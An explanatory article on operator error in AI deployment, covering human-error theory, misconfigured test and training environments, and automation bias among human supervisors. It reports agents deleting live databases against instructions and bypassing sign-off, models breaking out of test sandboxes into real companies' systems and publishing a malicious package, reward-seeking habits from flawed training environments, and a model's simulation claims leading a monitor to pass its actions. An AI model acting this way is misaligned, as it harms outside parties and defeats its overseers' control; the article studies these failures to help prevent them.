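# Operator error in AI deployment and how organisations guard against it

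## What counts as operator error in an AI system?

Operator errors in AI deployment are errors by the people who configure, test, release, run or supervise an AI system. An error is an act or omission that departs from what the operator intended or what the situation needed, without any intent to harm. This definition excludes deliberate attacks and defects in a model's own behaviour, although an operator's error and a model's behaviour often contribute to the same accident. Most of the vocabulary comes from decades of research by psychologists and engineers on human error in aircraft, nuclear power stations and hospitals.

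The subject has become more pressing as AI models have begun to work as agents, which act through tools over many steps, for instance by running code or sending requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 242 of them, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or looked on. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted the live database on which a company founder's business ran, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but the founder learned of the deletion only after it had happened. The databases rely on publicly reported cases, so the counts are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

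### Who the operators are

A developer's staff train, test and release a model, and the outside firms hired to build or run the tests belong in the same group. Other organisations configure the finished model for their own use by writing its standing instructions, choosing its tools and providing the passwords it needs. Other people supervise the model's work, such as an engineer who reviews an agent's changes to a program. One person can hold all these roles at once, such as a programmer working alone who runs an agent on her own files.

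Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines operators as the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products and services. This is roughly the middle group above. A tester at Anthropic who sets up an experiment wrongly commits an operator error in the broad sense, whether or not the company would call that person an operator.

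Such a case came to light in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that were meant to be sandboxes, isolated so that a model could act in them without reaching outside systems. The written instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, knew this. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

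*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the form the error takes in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do what it should. By these definitions, the operators' misunderstanding in this incident was the error, the open connection was the fault, and the failure occurred when the environment did not contain the model. A long time can therefore pass between an error and a failure.

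### Four kinds of error

The British psychologist James Reason sorted errors by what goes wrong in the person's thinking. *OntoPret* (2025), a paper on machine interpretation of human behaviour, summarises his scheme. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly. A lapse is a forgotten step. A mistake is a wrong plan, even if the person carries it out flawlessly. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually to take a shortcut rather than to do damage.

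Reason tied these types to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Skill-based performance is practised routine that needs little attention, like typing a familiar command, and it is where slips and lapses occur. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule that has worked before. In knowledge-based performance, the person knows no rule that applies and has to reason from an understanding of the system. Mistakes occur at the last two levels, when the rule does not fit or the understanding is wrong.

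A hypothetical case shows why the types matter. A retailer wants an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The engineer in charge means it to work on a copy of the database, but the agent ends up with write access to the live one, which lets it alter and delete records. By morning it has deleted the records of several thousand real customers.

Perhaps the engineer slipped. She knew which database she wanted but clicked the wrong line in a menu that listed the copy and the original next to each other under nearly identical names. A course on database safety would teach her nothing new. Clearly different names would help, as would requiring her to type "live" before the permission takes effect.

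An operator can also grant access correctly but forget to withdraw it. Suppose an agent needs access on Monday morning for a repair. The operator plans to withdraw it at noon, but a colleague calls her into a meeting and she forgets. A permission that expires after an hour or a checklist for closing the job would let her rely less on memory. Better labels wouldn't help, because she didn't misread anything.

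She may also have carried out her plan perfectly when the plan itself was wrong. At her last employer, "maintenance" accounts could only read data, so she gave the agent a maintenance account, but at this company such accounts can also write. That is a rule-based mistake. It would be a knowledge-based mistake if this were her first agent and she reasoned that an instruction forbidding changes to live records would make those changes impossible. As Wang and colleagues point out, such an instruction is a request that the agent weighs against others and can violate. A confirmation box would not have prevented either mistake, because she would have confirmed. She needed better information, from a display of what the account can actually do, a trial on dummy records or a reviewer who does not share her assumption.

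In a violation, the operator knows everything she needs to know but breaks a rule anyway. Suppose the company requires a second signature for write access to live data. The colleague who signs is on leave, the clean-up is due tomorrow, and the team has skipped the signature before without trouble, so she lends the agent her own credentials. Reminding her of the rule is pointless because she already knows it. Management has to find out why the rule is so hard to follow, then either make approval quick or make access technically impossible without it. Whether she also deserves a reprimand depends on what safety researchers call just culture, a rule of accountability that protects people who make or report honest errors, but not those who act recklessly.

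These remedies follow from the definitions, not from experiments, and real cases are seldom so easy to classify. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, together with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access key that someone had issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete production data, and nothing indicated this. Issuing the key looks like a mistake, since a false belief about what it allowed would explain the decision, but published accounts rarely show what the person thought at the time. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for human factors in cybersecurity, lists fatigue, misperception, lack of knowledge and optimism bias among the causes of wrong configuration. Fatigue seems more likely to cause slips and lapses, and lack of knowledge to cause mistakes, so an organisation that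 records only "misconfigured by staff" lacks the information it needs to choose a remedy.

### The conditions behind the error

In every version of the retailer's story, one engineer could give an agent power over live data in a single step, and no limit stopped the agent after its first hundred deletions. Both are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that come from earlier decisions about design, staffing or management and let a later error do harm. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out Reason's argument that nobody can predict the particular act that sets off an accident, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and remove them beforehand. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up.

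After an accident, people tend to focus on the last act before the damage. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome that the person could not yet see. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, follows the safety researcher Sidney Dekker in saying that this bias leads investigators to concentrate on what the operator did wrong and neglect what would have been the logical thing to do in the circumstances. In the retailer's case, they could focus on the engineer's wrong click and overlook that the engineer may have clicked on the right line of the same menu two hundred times.

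Accident statistics can have the same bias, because an investigator who stops at the last human act will find human error in almost every accident. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, and warn that the label "human error" tends to obscure the underlying causes.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety (the study of accidents as products of whole systems, including people and institutions), took the opposing view: "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs." Reducing error therefore requires changing the environment. Dobbe applies this to AI and adds that operators adapt the procedures designers write, because time is short or because experience has taught them something the designer does not know. Working practice drifts away from the manual in every system, so after an accident it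 is easy to show that the operator broke a rule. He also cites critics of AI regulation who fear that a duty of human oversight will leave front-line staff blamed for failures they can hardly control.

His main case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified her role as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and doing too little about complacency. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

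The Board's finding supports Leveson only in part, because its explanation still included the driver's conduct. Leveson's claim is also impossible to refute in its strongest form, since an investigator can always find some feature of the surroundings to blame. And a case chosen as an illustration cannot show how much error a better environment would prevent. The lesson is still hard to fault as advice on where to intervene, because if Uber had only replaced the driver, the next one would have worked the same uneventful hours with just as little oversight.

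Whose error an incident appears to be also depends on how far back an account traces the cause. In July, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the connection to a misconfiguration in a third party's environment. The two statements are compatible, because the first describes a false belief that both organisations shared and the second describes where that belief took effect. However, someone who read only the second would look for the error at Irregular.

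### A classification borrowed from aviation

Aviation investigators have a standard method for tracing causes back beyond the last act, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The armed forces also use it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), human error remains the leading cause of the department's mishaps, and the tool is meant to help safety staff explain how a mishap is connected to organisational weaknesses.

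Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI, replacing its four levels with three categories of their own. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors are the circumstances of use, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. This last name can mislead readers from aviation, because the errors are the AI agent's, not a human operator's. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

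The human operator's errors fall into the other two categories, system factors and contextual factors. System factors include the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that accompanies every use of an agent in a developer's product. They also include changes to training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company later suspected that the cause was several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Contextual factors include vague instructions and excessive tool access, meaning more tools or wider permissions than the task needs. Whichever of the four routes the retailer's engineer took, the result was excessive access. The agent's judgement that real customers were duplicates would count as its own cognitive error.

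Ezell and colleagues' adaptation lists no factors for staffing, supervision or management, which make up the upper half of HFACS. An investigator who relied on their list could establish that the agent had too much access, but not why one person could grant it unchecked. The scheme also needs evidence that outsiders rarely get, especially logs of what the agent received and did. When Ezell and colleagues applied it to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed confidential data, they could name possible causes in all three categories from public information, but could not confirm them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) states that incident analysis in AI safety "remains nascent".

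### What is particular to AI

One wrong setting in an AI system can affect thousands of runs, whereas a pilot who sets a switch wrongly endangers one flight. The person who chose the setting is usually not present for any of those runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which models could have reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed. It found incidents in six of them, about one in 23,500, the earliest from April. The runs did not all share one setting, so this ratio is not an error rate, but it shows that an occasional spot check would have had little chance of finding the incidents.

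A wrong setting also tends to leave the output looking normal, and it may never trigger an error message. The tests with the open connection produced transcripts like any others. Anthropic and Irregular noticed nothing until the review in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either.

Agents add a further difficulty because they may act on whatever access they find. Conventional software uses a permission only where a programmer has written code for it, so a surplus permission can go unused for years. An agent searches for ways to finish its task and may use the surplus permission to do so. Wang and colleagues recount from press reports that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned a software bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the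 two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It began deleting and recreating the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for roughly thirteen hours.

Reason's types fit this case badly, because nothing in the account suggests that anyone decided to break the sign-off rule, picked the wrong item or forgot a step. The rule's designers apparently assumed that only the engineer would use the engineer's access, and that assumption became a latent condition once an agent could inherit that access. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations, and that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible for such failures.

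## How do people misconfigure AI systems without noticing?

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a system whose code may be sound. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorted 772 cases from online platforms by root cause. The causes included settings that broke a rule about permitted values, settings that relied on an unavailable resource, incompatible components, and users who misunderstood what a setting meant. People usually report such cases because something has stopped working, so they are a poor guide to wrong settings that leave a system seeming to work. AI developers have disclosed several errors that went unnoticed for weeks or months because the system kept running.

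### An open connection in a sealed environment

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an Israeli security company, built the environments for the tests that went wrong. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released versions, because Anthropic wanted to know what they could do without them. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

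Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the network, which Irregular had set up, did have access. Anthropic later conceded that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. Requesting any outside website from inside the environment would probably have revealed it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be unrealistic. Staff who must open the connection for some tests and close it for others can easily leave it in the wrong setting, and an engineer who finds it open has no immediate reason for alarm.

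Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In the one with the most serious impact, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into its systems in four separate runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. In the third incident, an unreleased research model failed to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

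Irregular normally checks that its fictional names don't belong to real companies, but its staff missed this one. In a sealed environment, the shared name would have had no effect, and a target the model couldn't reach would have caused one failed test. Nobody had much reason to look for such faults while everyone believed the environment was sealed. These faults were latent conditions that were able to do harm because the connection was open.

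The logs did not make the problem obvious either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular adds that models left the simulation in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The log of a hacking exercise is also full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about behaviour the test is meant to produce. This made it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. It is a weaker excuse for missing the internet connection itself, because any contact with a public address is a sign that something is wrong in an environment meant to have no internet access.

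### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's staff started reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by 24 July.

The July review covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found another set with internet access that the review had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic said it had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search also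 had a weakness that resembled the original error, because the company had been wrong about which environments could reach the internet and then relied on its beliefs about internet access to choose which runs to review.

Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This search provides much stronger evidence than the July review because it did not depend on a list of which environments were connected to the internet.

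The wide search depended on a model's judgement, which a false description can mislead. Anthropic also ran another of its monitoring systems, likewise built on a Claude model, on the transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permissible. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The wide search did detect this incident, but the experiment shows how a wrong belief about an environment can also distort the review of what happened there.

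### Irregular's explanation

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), reported that a misconfigured Irregular environment had let its models reach the internet. One model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta among the affected developers, and Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* adds Google. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent assessment, but when four competitors hire the same tester, a single error can affect all of them.

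Irregular traced the incidents to one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out another inconsistency in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular had attributed the name clash to human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain and, among its lessons, the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is ready. The company's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the last of these.

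In November 2026 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that human error and time pressure were to blame for the incidents, Bloomberg reported. He said a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls wrongly configured for the specific tests. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said the company had made it the same day. He presumably meant the day of the discovery, because the incidents go back to January.

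Time pressure is a plausible cause. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation involving thousands of simulations, and one of its founders told Globes that the company had 50 employees while its work for the large developers was expanding. But a short deadline better explains skipping a long inspection than skipping a test that takes seconds. Lahav's account does not make clear whether an engineer forgot to close the connection (a lapse), closed the wrong one (a slip) or believed that the customer wanted it open (a mistake).

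Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the failures. Anthropic did take strict precautions elsewhere. In an effort that began in April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments. A test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk because it holds no secrets. Security teams mostly protect what is inside a system, but in this case people outside it needed protection.

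### Training environments that outran their reviewers

Anthropic's other large configuration problem of 2026 arose in its training process. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards it for success. Each task comes with an environment, which contains the software the model works in. A flawed environment can reinforce the wrong behaviour. For example, if the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training will encourage it to cheat.

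By spring 2026, Anthropic had expanded its checks from a few automated detectors to an automated review of every environment before and during training, but its staff were producing environments faster than the system could review them. Software could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide whether the flag was right, so faster flagging alone could not clear the backlog.

Some flaws in Anthropic's training setup showed up in the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview. In February, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in training environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

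Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task, for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. If the grading system also sees this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards and leave out the rest. Anthropic tries to prevent this, but it discovered that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to grading in a fraction of its training runs.

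Anthropic disclosed the extent of the error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an analysis of the disclosure by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the error affected around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. With the older Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that the company had not decided whether to keep the reasoning from graders at all.

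When a grader receives text it should not see, such as the model's reasoning, the model still completes tasks and earns rewards, so the mistake can go unnoticed. But the reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, and researchers who rely on it may miss other problems.

Redwood Research argues that the check would have taken little work. An inspector who read 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error, because if 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples include none is about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes, a test that doesn't require anyone to read samples. It estimates that noticing the fault in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work,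 and that a process to catch most faulty environments should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

These estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood calls its account of events inside Anthropic speculation. It also concedes that an inspector would have needed to know that exposed reasoning counted as a fault. It guessed that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Anthropic's later explanation partly fits this guess. The company traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments, and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. It did not say who had been responsible for checking the environments.

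In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month to rebuild this software. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Many questionable environments had therefore entered production under the earlier checks, though they had not necessarily damaged a model.

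Human reviewers had also dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many valid flags reviewers dismissed or why. Better detection would not have helped in those cases, because the detector had already found the flaw.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists further errors in its headings, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

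### Smaller changes that seemed harmless

A training choice can look safe because a test is too imprecise to detect the damage. Anthropic had a few early training environments for Mythos 5 that taught the model to accept failure if a task was impossible. Staff had weak evidence that these environments made the model lazy, so the company trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended), but the difference was within the variation staff had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

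Anthropic now considers this a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. They then measured biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. A model did the scoring in simulated scenarios, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The original decision shows a common error, which is to assume a change is harmless because its measured effect is too small to distinguish from noise.

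Changes to a system prompt can take effect much faster than changes to training. In 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, published explanations of two such cases. In one, on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the version that answers posts on X, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt changes. Someone made the change deliberately, so the clearest operator error was having a review process that a person could bypass. Users noticed the problem because the replies were obviously out of place.

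On 7 July an xAI update to separate code brought back instructions for Grok that the company no longer intended to use, apparently by accident, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. For about 16 hours Grok echoed extremist posts and produced antisemitic replies. The language model itself had not changed, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing. Staff saw the replies the next morning and identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions.

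Anthropic took some time to find three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. According to its postmortem that September, one bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a server misconfiguration, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a change in how the software selected each next piece of text.

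Users complained, but the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Together these obstacles, each reasonable or accidental, delayed the diagnosis by weeks.

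### Why nothing looked wrong

These accounts come from organisations that found an error and published it, so they leave out errors that stay hidden for longer. Even so, several of these errors arose where one group's work depended on another's. Anthropic described a network that Irregular controlled, and an xAI update to one piece of code changed instructions that reached the model from elsewhere. Involving a second group can seem to add a second check, but if each group relies on the other to check, neither does.

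People also assumed that systems worked as described, without checking. Anthropic had a prompt that ruled out internet access and a policy that kept reasoning away from graders, and xAI believed its old instructions were no longer in use. Rereading the descriptions would have confirmed these beliefs. A useful test has to be able to show that a description is wrong, for example by requesting an outside website or printing the full instructions the model receives.

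Waiting for harm is a poor way to find a dangerous setting, because the setting can be common while its consequences are rare, as they were in Anthropic's tests. A single attempt to reach the internet from an affected environment would have exposed the fault, whether or not a model had ever used the connection.

Growth makes such faults harder to find because a review process can become inadequate without anyone changing it. When Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, it used one set of 40 exercises. The company later added more sets and outside partners, and in spring 2026 its training environments similarly outgrew its capacity to review them. Models also became more capable, which made the same wrong setting more dangerous. A weak model that found an open connection would probably have done little with it, but by 2026, according to Irregular, most leading models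 could easily have broken into the website with the matching name.

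## Why do human supervisors miss an AI system's mistakes?

Organisations often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. A doctor reads a model's diagnosis before acting on it, an engineer approves an agent's commands, and a reviewer sorts alerts, like the Anthropic staff who dismissed valid flags about training environments. Psychologists studied this kind of supervision in aircraft and industrial plants decades before language models existed. They found that even motivated people do it poorly, partly because of the automation itself.

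### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered industrial plants in which machines control the process and people step in when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. They become harder still because operators no longer do the easy work that kept them in practice and aware of what the plant was doing.

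An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. But that operator has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than usual. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people forget knowledge they never apply.

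Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. A similar problem could arise in software, where many engineers who review agents' code learned by writing code themselves. The studies Bainbridge cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they are better evidence of how much skill helps than of how quickly it fades.

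Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects the same difficulty when companies let AI agents respond first to alarms about running software. He is responding to a proposal that agents fix what they can and call an engineer only when they are stuck. He fears that an agent will attempt a repair and make the problem worse. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent was still making more. His prediction fits Bainbridge's argument, since engineers would see only the hardest incidents and get no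 practice on easier ones.

People also struggle to monitor a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

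Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the operator cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. In 2025, Claude's ability to recover from isolated errors helped hide Anthropic's infrastructure bugs from the company's tests.

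### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Supervisors can miss the same fault for several reasons. One is vigilance decline, the loss of attention during a long, uneventful watch, which can occur even without automation. Another is complacency, which is checking too little because a system has worked well so far. In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, which was steering itself on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged both drivers' errors but found that Autopilot's design had allowed the Tesla driver to disengage from driving for long periods.

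Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from an automated aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

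The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18, so the aid raised the miss rate from 3% to 41%. Both groups faced the same events, so boredom alone cannot explain the difference. On six other occasions, the aid's instructions contradicted the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

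These students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Evidently, knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough to make people look for them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They made fewer errors when the aid was right but many more when it failed. An organisation that counted only total errors would be right to keep such an aid, but it would miss this shift, which is a change for the worse if the aid tends to fail in the most dangerous situations.

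### Doctors working with fallible models

Trials with professionals are a better guide to supervised work than simulator studies with students, who have little expertise and little at stake. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

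Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which may make wrong answers more convincing. The review calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* does report a randomised trial of what happens when a model's advice is wrong, conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

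Physicians who saw only error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the whole loss came from those three, the effect on them was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

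The trial did not include a group without AI, so it cannot separate any harm done by wrong recommendations from the loss of the help that correct ones would have given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with no advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

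Professionals can also give a model too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Telling these physicians to distrust AI more would probably have made their results worse. A supervisor has to recognise when the model is right and when it is wrong, and general suspicion doesn't help with that.

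Most of these experiments used written cases, and the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. In practice a doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

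This is good news about routine use, but it is little evidence of how doctors respond to a serious error. If the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had checked those assessments. The experiments with planted errors address a narrower question but give clearer evidence, and they consistently show that many professionals follow wrong advice they could have rejected.

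### Few real alerts among many false ones

People who supervise AI agents often see only what an automatic monitor flags. The value of their work then depends on the base rate, the share of actions examined by the monitor that are harmful. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
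|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All actions | about 209 | about 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts, about 4%, concern a harmful action, because the monitor's 2% error rate applies to a very large number of harmless actions.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert needs almost 35 hours to find the nine real ones. Her first 20 alerts have about a 40% chance of all being false. By then she has learned that alerts are usually harmless, so she will probably check the next one less carefully. If she dismissed every alert without reading it, she would be right 96% of the time but would miss all nine real ones.

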